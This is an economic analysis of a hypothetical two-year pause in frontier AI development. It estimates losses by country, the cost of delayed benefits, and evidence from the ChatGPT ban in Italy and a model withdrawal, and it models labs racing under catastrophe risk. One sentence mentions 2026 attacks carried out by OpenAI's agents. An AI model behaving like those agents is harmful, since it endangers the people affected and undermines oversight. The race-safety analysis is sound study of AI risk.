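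Later access to better models could hurt poorer countries because they are short of teachers, doctors and engineers, and a better model could do more good where the alternative is no expert at all. But existing models can already meet some of that need. In a World Bank pilot in Nigeria in 2024, pupils who attended six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot based on GPT-4 did much better in tests than those who did not. The chatbot is now several generations old, and most schools still don't use anything like it.

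That supports the view that a lack of electricity, internet access and trained staff holds poor countries back more than the quality of the best model does. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) warns that economies without the physical, digital and institutional foundations to use AI risk being left behind. It also notes that models trained mainly on English text from rich countries may need a lot of adaptation. The reference pause allows developers below its threshold to adapt them.

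Poor countries would probably neither gain nor lose much from a two-year pause, except where it delayed something they could use immediately, such as a new medicine. Two years is too short to build a national grid or reform a school system, and governments struggling with debt may not start. Countries that sell office work abroad, such as the Philippines, have more to gain from a pause because better chatbots threaten their call centres.

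### Winners and losers

| | Main losses | Main gains | Net effect during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chip and server orders | Few | Large loss, about 3% of GDP a year |
| South Korea | Chip orders, perhaps lower memory prices | Few | Loss of about 0.8% of GDP a year, several times more if prices fall |
| Netherlands | Delayed machine orders | Few | Small loss |
| Gulf states | Data-centre projects, value of AI stakes | Lower spending on chips | Small loss of output, larger risk to state funds |
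| United States | Output, share values, tax | Lower interest rates | Small loss relative to income, largest in dollars |
| California | Tax on stock pay and capital gains | Few | $3–4 billion of revenue, or more |
| China | Research and investment | Fewer chip imports, no wider gap with the US | Uncertain |
| Rich countries that mainly use AI | Later models | Cheaper inference and memory chips | Small gain at first |
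| Poor countries that import energy | Later models, some exports | Cheaper inference, lower interest rates | Close to zero |
| Electricity customers on crowded grids | Possible share of idle plants | Lower power prices | Probably a gain |

On economic grounds alone, Taiwan would resist most, followed by South Korea. Neither could easily block a pause, because both sell mainly to the two countries that would impose it and rely on the United States for protection, so they would be more likely to ask for compensation. The Gulf states would probably seek exemptions for projects already under construction. Governments of European countries without a major chip industry have the least financial reason to object.

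American resistance to a pause would probably be stronger than a loss of 0.1% of GDP suggests, because the losses would fall on shareholders and a few powerful companies, while millions of customers would share the gains. But a government's finances do not determine its position. California's budget depends on AI share prices more than almost any other state's, yet its legislature is considering a cap on research compute.

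The two-year reference pause costs US public finances about $58 billion in the middle case, with a range of about zero to $530 billion. The earlier estimates of lost output and market value already include most of this cost.

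## Valuing benefits that arrive late

The estimates of lost output leave out what people would have gained from better models during and after the halt. A two-year halt delays any benefits those models would have brought, such as cheaper software or new medicines. Valuing that delay requires a simple formula and a forecast of AI's effect on the economy, and most of the uncertainty is in the forecast.

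### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose AI will bring benefits worth b(t) dollars a year at each future date t. At a discount rate r, their present value is:

V = ∫ b(t) e^(−rt) dt

If every benefit arrives d years late, the extra discounting multiplies the total by e^(−rd), so the loss is:

loss = V × (1 − e^(−rd))

For a two-year delay at 5%, that is about 9.5% of the present value. (Discounting once a year instead of continuously gives 9.3%.)

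| Share of present value lost | 3% discount rate | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year late | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2 years late | 5.8% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 4 years late | 11.3% | 18.1% | 33.0% |

If AI brought a steady $100 billion a year forever, the benefits would be worth $2 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. A two-year delay would reduce that value by about $190 billion, a little less than two years of benefits.

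The cost is much higher if the economy never recovers the lost growth. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that an extra 0.1% of growth in a single year is worth about $1 trillion. Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* derives a similar figure for the United States. An extra 0.1% of growth adds about $90 to annual output per person, or $30.6 billion for 340 million people. Because later growth builds on the higher level, this gain recurs every year. Over the roughly 25 working years the average American has left, it adds up to $765 billion before discounting. Clancy adds $479 billion for better health, for a total of about $1.2 trillion. A fuller version of the model, which includes discounting and future generations, gives the same total.

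Suppose instead that a pause removes the 0.1% and the economy regains it after two years. The lost income is then about $61 billion, less than a tenth of the $765 billion. Krier's figure is therefore a good estimate of the cost of a pause only if the loss lasts for decades.

The gap might stay open, though. If AI permanently raised the growth rate, an economy two years behind would be poorer at every later date than it could have been. The 9.5% formula would still hold, but it would apply to a very large sum. The gap closes only if the benefits eventually level off or developers catch up after the halt.

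### From small gains to explosive growth

The measured productivity gains from AI are small so far. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) uses a survey in which British firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years. The Bank estimates that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. It attributes most of the recent pickup in productivity to the business cycle, partly because industries that use little AI also improved.

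The same firms expect much more from the next three years, about 0.9 points a year. They expect roughly half of that to come from faster growth in output and the rest from slower growth in employment, so the relevant figure for estimating lost output is about 0.45 points. Firms may be too optimistic about a technology they have just paid for, or too cautious about models they haven't seen.

Forecasts of explosive growth depend on a feedback loop, which Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models in three linked parts. Spending on chips and research builds up "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how well algorithms use it. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Automating those tasks raises output, and the economy invests some of the extra output in more compute.

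In this model, a halt to training would stop AI from learning new tasks, but companies could still run more copies of it on the tasks it already does. How well extra copies substitute for further training depends on how much the remaining human work slows everything else. If a company can produce designs a hundred times faster but still needs the same engineers to approve them, more copies add little and only a better model would help.

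GATE has limits that matter when estimating the cost of a pause. It assumes an ideal planner who invests to maximise everyone's consumption, and it leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, so pausing AI in the model would look more like a halt to all technical progress than it would in reality. The model also treats algorithmic improvements as a single quantity and ignores shortages of training data, which could make AI progress look too smooth.

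The table shows how much the forecast matters. It assumes that AI adds a fixed number of percentage points to US growth each year for ten years, after which the gains persist but stop growing. It uses a 5% discount rate and today's US output of about $33 trillion, and ignores ordinary growth.

| AI's addition to yearly growth | Present value of the benefits | Cost of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
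| 0.15 points, similar to British gains so far | $8 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 0.45 points, as British firms expect | $24 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 3 points | $179 trillion | $17 trillion |
| 10 points | $856 trillion | $81 trillion |

The same two-year delay costs more than a hundred times as much in the last row as in the first. The last row is also the least reliable, because such fast growth would change the discount rate. McCluskey expects interest rates of about 11% in 2029 if AI booms without regulation. At that rate, the delay would cost $56 trillion instead of $81 trillion. People who were about to become far richer would also care less about an extra dollar.

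### How much of the value needs new models

The table assumes that a pause delays all of AI's benefits, which is too pessimistic because existing models stay in use. Most of their effect may still be to come. The Bank of England finds that AI's contribution to British growth in 2026 came mainly from companies that build and install the technology, with little yet from its wider use. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, notes that during the American computer boom, productivity also rose first in the industries that made the equipment and software, and later in the industries that used them most.

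Whether slow adoption makes a pause in AI development less costly depends on why adoption is slow. If each model takes five years to spread, a model that arrives two years late also spreads two years late, and slow adoption only moves the loss further into the future. But if firms have a backlog, and are still connecting the models of 2025 to their records when those of 2027 come out, they can use the pause to work through it. The pause would then cost less, because firms would not have started using the new models right away anyway.

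There is some evidence of a backlog. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect companies to need decades to reorganise their work around AI. Some companies are restricting its use. Goldman Sachs, for example, has barred non-engineers from advanced AI tools because of concerns about risk, cost and productivity. A better model would not remove the concerns about risk and cost.

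Software companies have moved faster, so they are a useful test of whether the gains from a given set of tools last. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares Microsoft engineers who started using two AI coding tools in early January with engineers who used neither, counting the pull requests (proposed code changes) the company accepted from each engineer. The adopters' gain was still present when the study ended in late April, whereas an earlier study of the coding tool Cursor in open-source projects found that the initial benefit faded within a few months. Four months is short compared with a two-year pause, and engineers who choose a new tool early may differ from those who don't.

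Spending data suggest that many customers don't need the most capable model. For example, Fable 5 accounts for 11% of the revenue from Anthropic's tools. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces July figures from Ramp, which issues business payment cards. Of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models, 28.0% went to Opus 4.8 and 8.3% to Sonnet 4.6. Both are cheaper than Fable 5, and each received a larger share of the spending.

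But some cheaper models are also new. According to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, business customers were soon spending more on Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model that Anthropic launched in late July, than on Fable 5. Customers evidently wanted a new model at the right price, and a pause would have stopped Opus 5 too. OpenAI's annualised revenue also rose by 35% in part of one quarter, partly because of the launch of GPT 5.6. Some of that money probably came from competitors' customers, so the increase overstates the new model's value to society.

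Developers can also get more from an existing model by building better products around it. When export controls took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks in June 2026, developers focused on the software around the models, according to The AI Daily Brief. Two companies built a system for legal work in which a cheap open-weight model did the tasks and Anthropic's Opus model advised it. The system did better than Opus alone and cost a fraction as much. Another company had several models answer the same hard question, with one model judging the answers and another combining them. Under the reference pause, frontier companies couldn't do this kind of work to make their models more capable, but their customers could.

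Using research chips to serve customers during a pause would make up for some of the missing improvement. Gan notes that in one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. If the laboratory gave customers all its compute, they would have 3.7 times as much. If value rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the service would be worth nearly twice as much.

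The gain across all AI companies would be far smaller. Frontier research uses roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, so giving that compute to other users would increase their supply by a third. By the same square-root rule, the value they get would rise by about 15%. If AI has raised American productivity by the 0.5% that British firms report, that rise would be worth about $25 billion a year to the United States.

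Even that is probably too high. The estimate of lost investment assumes that companies respond to the freed chips by buying fewer new ones, which leaves customers with less extra computing power. Some of the chips may also not suit customers' needs. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. The benefit would also be temporary, because developers will want their chips back when research resumes in January 2029, and a business that had come to rely on cheap inference could see its bill rise.

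### When the delay is medical

Medical delays need their own calculation because a medicine that arrives two years late is worth nothing to a patient who has died in the meantime, whereas money keeps most of its value over the same delay.

Suppose a better model would have helped researchers find a drug that prevents 20,000 American deaths a year and gives each patient ten more years of life. If the drug arrives two years late, 40,000 people miss it and lose a total of 400,000 years of life. Clancy uses the US health department's estimates of the value of a year of life, which range from $282,000 to $1.5 million. At the lower value the delay costs $113 billion, and at the higher value $600 billion.

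The calculation assumes that only the new model could have found the drug. If existing models, with more computing time, have an even chance of finding it on schedule, the expected loss is half as large. Once a drug is found, making it and testing it on patients usually takes years, and a pause doesn't interrupt trials already under way, so most deaths from a delayed discovery would come in the 2030s. If hospitals and laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, one more candidate might have had to wait anyway.

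A similar problem arises in basic science, where one finding often makes the next possible. A method that arrives two years late can delay everything built on it, and nobody can list in advance the discoveries that would have followed. But scientists would keep today's models during the pause and could use them more if inference became cheaper.

Clancy's calculation gives a rough way to estimate the health benefits the whole country would lose in a pause. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years each year for decades. Making one year's progress 5% faster would add 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to each person's life. Clancy values this health gain at about 63% of the extra income from the same progress. That ratio would overstate the health loss if AI improved office work more than medicine, and understate it if medicine gained more.

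### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ruled that it broke privacy law. Access returned on 28 April. Economists have used those four weeks to measure what people lose without the tool, but they disagree, even about the effect on programmers.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares more than 36,000 users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after Italy's ban on ChatGPT began. Experienced Italian programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing faults. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's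 mistakes may have been slowing beginners down.

The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that programmers who belonged to an organisation were 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days, then quickly recovered. The 2024 version replaces that analysis, so the 50% figure is a poor basis for an estimate.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a larger and more lasting effect. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. Italians' output fell by 6.4%, and their uptake of new programming languages was 8.4% lower. Access to ChatGPT for writing code helped beginners most, which contradicts the 2024 study.

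The two studies cover periods of different lengths, which probably explains part of the difference in their results. In the first four days of a ban, programmers can finish work they have already planned without help, while a longer ban also affects the planning and testing of whatever comes next. The studies also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky record whether someone did anything on a given day, which misses the lost output of a programmer who still works every day but gets less done. The longer study is the better guide to a pause, though both probably understate the value of the technology because GitHub's coding assistant still worked, rival chatbots were available, and some Italians got around the block with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

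Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in the Italian companies whose work was most exposed to it fell about 9% behind shares in the less exposed ones. Small and new companies suffered most, while the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

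Four weeks without ChatGPT cannot explain a 9% loss in company value. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing an entire month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.4%. The gap also didn't close in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and his co-authors suggest that investors lost confidence in these companies' prospects because of uncertainty about privacy rules. If so, the 9% mainly reflects fear of later restrictions, and the same fear might make investors doubt the end date of a pause.

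The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy made fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The events of June 2026 are closer to a pause because users lost only the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. It restored access on 1 July, after officials had worked with the company for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

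*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the withdrawal to test whether the better model made a difference. Fable 5 had solved 80.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. The study examined pull requests from people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which normally records the model behind each change. It found that people did not get more done with Fable 5.

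The timing makes it unlikely that another cause hid a benefit, because that cause would have had to affect only Fable 5 users, start on 12 June and end on 1 July. The study also measures the overall effect of changing models, including differences in speed and usage limits. A more capable model might not help people finish more work if it is slower or they reach its usage limits sooner.

Still, users had the model for only three days before they lost it, hardly enough time to learn what it could do. Counting pull requests also misses improvements in quality, and a better model might let someone attempt a harder project that produces fewer of them. The result is evidence against assuming that an 11-point gain on a test brings an equal gain in output. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a two-year pause, which would hold back several generations of models.

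### Losing a tool and not getting a better one

People who lose a tool have to change how they work. A company may have written its procedures around a chatbot, and its employees may have stopped practising the skills that the chatbot replaced. Nobody has built anything around a model that doesn't exist yet, so a pause causes none of this disruption. In this respect, the Italian studies make a pause look more expensive than it would be.

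In other respects, these episodes make a pause look less costly than it would be. During Italy's four-week ban, a programmer could switch to a rival chatbot or put off a difficult task until ChatGPT came back. During a worldwide pause, nobody can buy the better model anywhere, and two years is too long to put most work off. The loss also grows as the pause goes on. On the first day, the best model available is the same as it would have been without the pause. By the end of 2028, customers are missing two years of improvements. A four-week ban is too short to show that growing loss, so neither episode provides a number for the formula.

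### The range for the reference pause

The estimate for the reference pause applies the growth table to the share of benefits that need models better than today's. The spending data and the June withdrawal are evidence that this share is fairly low, while the rapid success of Opus 5 is evidence that it is higher.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's addition to yearly US growth, for ten years | 0.15 points | 0.45 points | 3 points |
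| Share that needs new models | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| After the pause | Developers catch up by the end of 2030 | Benefits stay two years late | Benefits stay two years late |
| Cost | $50 billion | $1.1 trillion | $14 trillion |

In the middle case, only about $150 billion of the loss falls in 2027 and 2028. The rest comes later and depends heavily on what happens after research resumes. If developers catch up by the end of 2030, helped by stockpiled chips, the middle estimate of the total loss drops to about $300 billion. If the economy stays behind for 25 years, as in Clancy's calculation, the estimate rises to $3.7 trillion before discounting.

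The high case leaves out explosive growth, which would make the delay far more expensive. Anyone who assumes explosive growth when estimating the benefits should also assume it when estimating the risks.

The middle estimate is lower than the $3 trillion loss for investors, although a technology's benefits should normally exceed its makers' profits. The two figures use different forecasts. The investor estimate starts from a $37 trillion valuation of AI companies, which assumes much faster growth than British firms expect, and those companies also sell worldwide. The two figures also overlap, because AI companies would have kept some of the benefits as profit.

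The two-year reference pause would cost the United States about $1.1 trillion in delayed income in the middle case, with a range of $50 billion to $14 trillion. Delayed health benefits would add about $0.7 trillion to the middle figure, based on Clancy's ratio.

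## When one company, state or country stops alone

In the reference pause, everyone complies. A company that stops alone bears most of the cost of stopping, while its rivals continue the work, sometimes with its former staff and chips. The table shows why each of two equal companies might keep going even though both would prefer to stop together. It gives one company's profit, in invented figures.

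| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Company continues | $14 billion | $6 billion |

The companies face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $10 billion if both pause and $6 billion if both continue, so both prefer a joint pause. But if its rival pauses, a company earns $14 billion by continuing instead of $10 billion by pausing, and if its rival continues, it earns $6 billion instead of $2 billion. Each company earns more by continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue and each earns $4 billion less than under a joint pause.

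### When a catastrophe would hit both

The table leaves out the danger that makes people want a pause. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out both companies' profits, and its chance is 30% if one company continues and 40% if both do. The expected profits become:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | $10 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Company continues | $9.8 billion | $3.6 billion |

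A company that expects its rival to pause does slightly better by pausing too. If it expects its rival to continue, it does better by continuing, because pausing alone would give up the market and remove only a little of the danger. It is therefore stable for both companies to pause or for both to continue, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

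In this example, a joint pause holds only if the chance of catastrophe from one company continuing is above about 29%. A company gains by stopping alone only if the chance of catastrophe when both race is above about 77%. Both thresholds are very high because a company can lose no more than its own profits, while a catastrophe would also hurt everyone else. A risk that the public would find intolerable can therefore be too small to make either company stop.

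### Gan's model of three laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three laboratories. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its compute for safety research, chooses what share to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest.

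The laboratories have two reasons to go fast. First, a laboratory that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. Being a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other raises its chance of winning from 33% to 55%. Second, a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, so each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

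Delay is useful in the model because safety research continues in the meantime. A laboratory accepts another month of delay if the month removes enough danger, and Gan calculates how much is enough:

required cut in danger = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the sum is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger that equals 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that binds all three laboratories, none gains a lead or ignores part of the danger, so a month's pause needs to remove only 0.25%.

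| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then sets κ so that the laboratories choose to spend half their compute on research. The model's contribution is the difference between that race and the other rows. The last row is closest to a policy a government might adopt, and it leaves a much higher risk than the 69-month rule.

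Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if each laboratory already counts all the danger from its own research. Laboratories race this fast only when they both compete for the prize and ignore two thirds of the danger, because ignoring the danger also makes them more willing to take risks to win.

### Why halving research does not double the wait

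If all the laboratories cut research from 50% of their compute to 25%, the period lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1. Because research speed in Gan's models rises with the square root of compute, halving the compute leaves about 71% of the speed. At that speed, 18 months of work would take 25.5 months. But the laboratories' compute also doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year and a slower laboratory does more of its work with a larger stock of chips. The new length, T, satisfies:

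2^(T/12) = 1 + √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 3.59

This gives T ≈ 12 × log₂ 3.59 ≈ 22.1 months. A rule that halves research compute would therefore add about four months. That result holds only if the chips keep arriving, but companies that could use only half as many for research might order fewer.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Suppose one laboratory cuts research to 0.06% of its compute, the level under the common rule, and the other two respond as they like. They cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If one laboratory adopts a milder limit of 10%, it achieves 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

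About 14 points of the 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe come from Gan's assumption that each laboratory creates a third of the danger. Nearly all of that third then disappears when one company stops. If the danger instead depends mainly on the most advanced model, a company that stops while its rivals overtake it reduces the danger very little.

The rivals' slowdown is also uncertain. It depends on how large the prize is relative to the rest of a laboratory's value, and rivals may speed up if the prize is smaller. In Gan's baseline, which is on the boundary between the two responses, a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals.

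The same model gives a rough estimate of what a company would lose by stopping alone. If it finishes two years after two rivals that had been level with it, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 8%. Including the delay in its other income, it loses about 42% of its value, compared with about 6% if all three finish two years late. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, the middle of Anthropic's target range before it went public, the loss is about $590 billion if it stops alone and about $80 billion if all three stop.

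Most of the extra $510 billion is a transfer to rivals, who win the prize the company gives up. A lone pause is therefore ruinous for the company's shareholders, fairly cheap for society, and not very effective. The loss would be smaller if the company used its stockpiled chips to catch up afterwards.

### What open publication would do

Gan also considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. They then all work from the same frontier, so research no longer gives any of them a lead. Each laboratory's research also moves everyone closer to danger at once, which makes the laboratory weigh that danger in full. The laboratories slow to the pace the common rule would set, even though no rule limits their speed.

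In practice, a company would keep some findings to itself or publish them late, which would restore part of its lead. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom the model leaves out, and people who want to misuse them. A company that had to give away its discoveries would struggle to raise money for research. This difficulty is partly why the laboratories in the model slow down, but it would also stop research that people want. The result is more useful for explaining why secrecy intensifies a race than as a policy.

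### How much depends on the assumed inputs

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. The most important input is the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If it is below about 12%, the laboratories would want to spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5% to 10%, though the questions were broader than this one.

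The model's results also depend on safety research being productive. Gan sets its productivity to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only mean spending longer with dangerous AI models, and even the common rule would not slow anyone. Anyone who doubts that researchers would learn much in two more years has reason to doubt the 69-month result too.

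Other inputs matter less. If the race takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4%. The number of competitors has a larger effect on the length of the race, which takes 27.7 months with two laboratories and 14.6 with four. The model assumes that laboratories earn nothing from customers during the race. Adding that income could slow the race, because laboratories would earn money from chips they took off research, or speed it up, because better models attract more customers.

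### Whether rivals would follow

An older model leads to a similar conclusion about competition but a different one about secrecy. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team chooses a level of safety once, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety.

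With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader can afford this much safety before its rival gains by undercutting it:

leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster). With a gap of 0.2 between the teams and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. The most dangerous race is a close one between bitter rivals. Information about the size of the gap makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has a reason to cut safety.

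*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds instead that secrecy makes restraint harder. In its model, two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. Information about a rival can lead a team to cut corners when it has only one choice, but over a long race it lets a company slow down without fear of falling far behind, because the company would soon notice if its rival sped up.

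In their model, safety improves at a steady rate g, measured against a top development speed of 1, and danger arises when the leading company's capability gets ahead of it. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If it is between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
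- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at every stage is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The middle range is wider when a rival's progress reduces a company's profit more, and it would disappear if rivals' progress did not reduce each other's profits. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A company might accept such a small loss for safety or its reputation, though a strict profit-maximiser would not.

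Companies that can hide their progress have another reason to cheat. If two companies agree to work at half their top speed to improve safety, and each learns of the other's capabilities six months late, one could secretly return to full speed and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed research before its rival responds. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten that delay.

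Seeing quickly that a rival has stopped does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, each company would like the other to stop first, and with fast news each loses less by waiting. Trust also matters, because if each company thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if the other had.

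A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that companies copy each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. They also made fewer unsafe choices when the risk to themselves was highest, but the estimate of that effect was too imprecise to rely on. Players in a game have no shareholders or safety staff, so the experiment is only weak evidence about AI companies.

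### What the White House Accord leaves out

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of them develop frontier models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth is the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
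- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The one-page document has no penalties and no limit on speed, and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no way of enforcing it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as solved.

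The companies have since agreed to deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and publishing a plan for technical controls, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards in place. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. It can still lower the risk if audits lead laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though capability research would also rise to 75% of compute. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4.1%.

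The model may slightly understate the accord's benefits because it leaves out audits. An auditor who finds a serious fault may embarrass a company into delaying an AI model, which limits speed in practice. Audits could also help rivals trust each other if the audits covered unreleased AI models and the companies shared the results. But the accord does not require companies to publish anything, so a company considering a pause learns little about whether its competitors would also pause.

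### Anthropic's dropped commitment

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

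The payoff table supports part of that argument. A company that expects its rivals to race loses heavily by stopping, and it loses influence over how the industry develops. But in Gan's results, one laboratory's restraint still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, so stopping alone has some effect. The argument is strongest if danger depends on the leading model. It is weaker if each company's models are dangerous in their own right, as in the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents.

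Dropping the promise also had a drawback that Anthropic's argument leaves out. When either racing or restraint could be stable, each company needs a reason to expect restraint from the others, and a public commitment gives them one. The old promise was a fairly weak reason, because Anthropic judged its own safeguards and could rewrite the policy, as it eventually did. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop would be much easier to keep and would give those rivals a clearer reason to respond, though antitrust law might be an obstacle.

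Anthropic later delayed one pretraining run, but this does not restore the commitment, because the company set the length of the delay in advance instead of making it depend on whether its safeguards were ready.

### Measuring leakage

Bans by a single state or country raise a similar problem. Leakage is activity that moves to places or companies a restriction does not cover:

leakage rate = extra activity elsewhere because of the ban ÷ activity the ban stops

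If a state's ban stops 1,000 megawatts of data centres and developers build 700 megawatts in neighbouring states as a result, the leakage rate is 70% and the ban reduces total capacity by only 300 megawatts. It is hard to work out how much of the growth in neighbouring states would have happened anyway.

In the best-known case, Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used a lot of land and power. By 2020, data centres accounted for about 7% of the country's electricity use. The government ended the moratorium in January 2022 and then rationed new capacity, awarding about 80 megawatts to four operators in 2023.

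Across the strait from Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 the market research firm DC Byte put the total for its capital, Johor Bahru, at about 1,600 megawatts, including projects under construction or planned. Johor offered cheaper land and power than Singapore and was close enough to serve customers there with little delay.

It would be a mistake to attribute all of that growth to the moratorium. Suppose Singapore would otherwise have added 150 megawatts a year, or 450 over three years. Dividing Johor's 1,600 megawatts by 450 gives a leakage rate of more than 350%, which makes no sense as a measure of displaced projects. If two thirds of the 450 megawatts moved to Johor, the leakage rate is 67%, and the moratorium explains less than a fifth of Johor's total. Much of the rest probably came from the AI boom, which began after the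 moratorium had ended. (The 150 megawatts and the two thirds are guesses, since nobody knows what Singapore would have built.)

Whether leakage makes a ban a failure depends on the ban's purpose. Singapore wanted to save its own land and electricity, and it did so even when projects moved to Johor. A government that wanted to slow AI development would have achieved almost nothing with the same ban.

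### New York and the ballot measures

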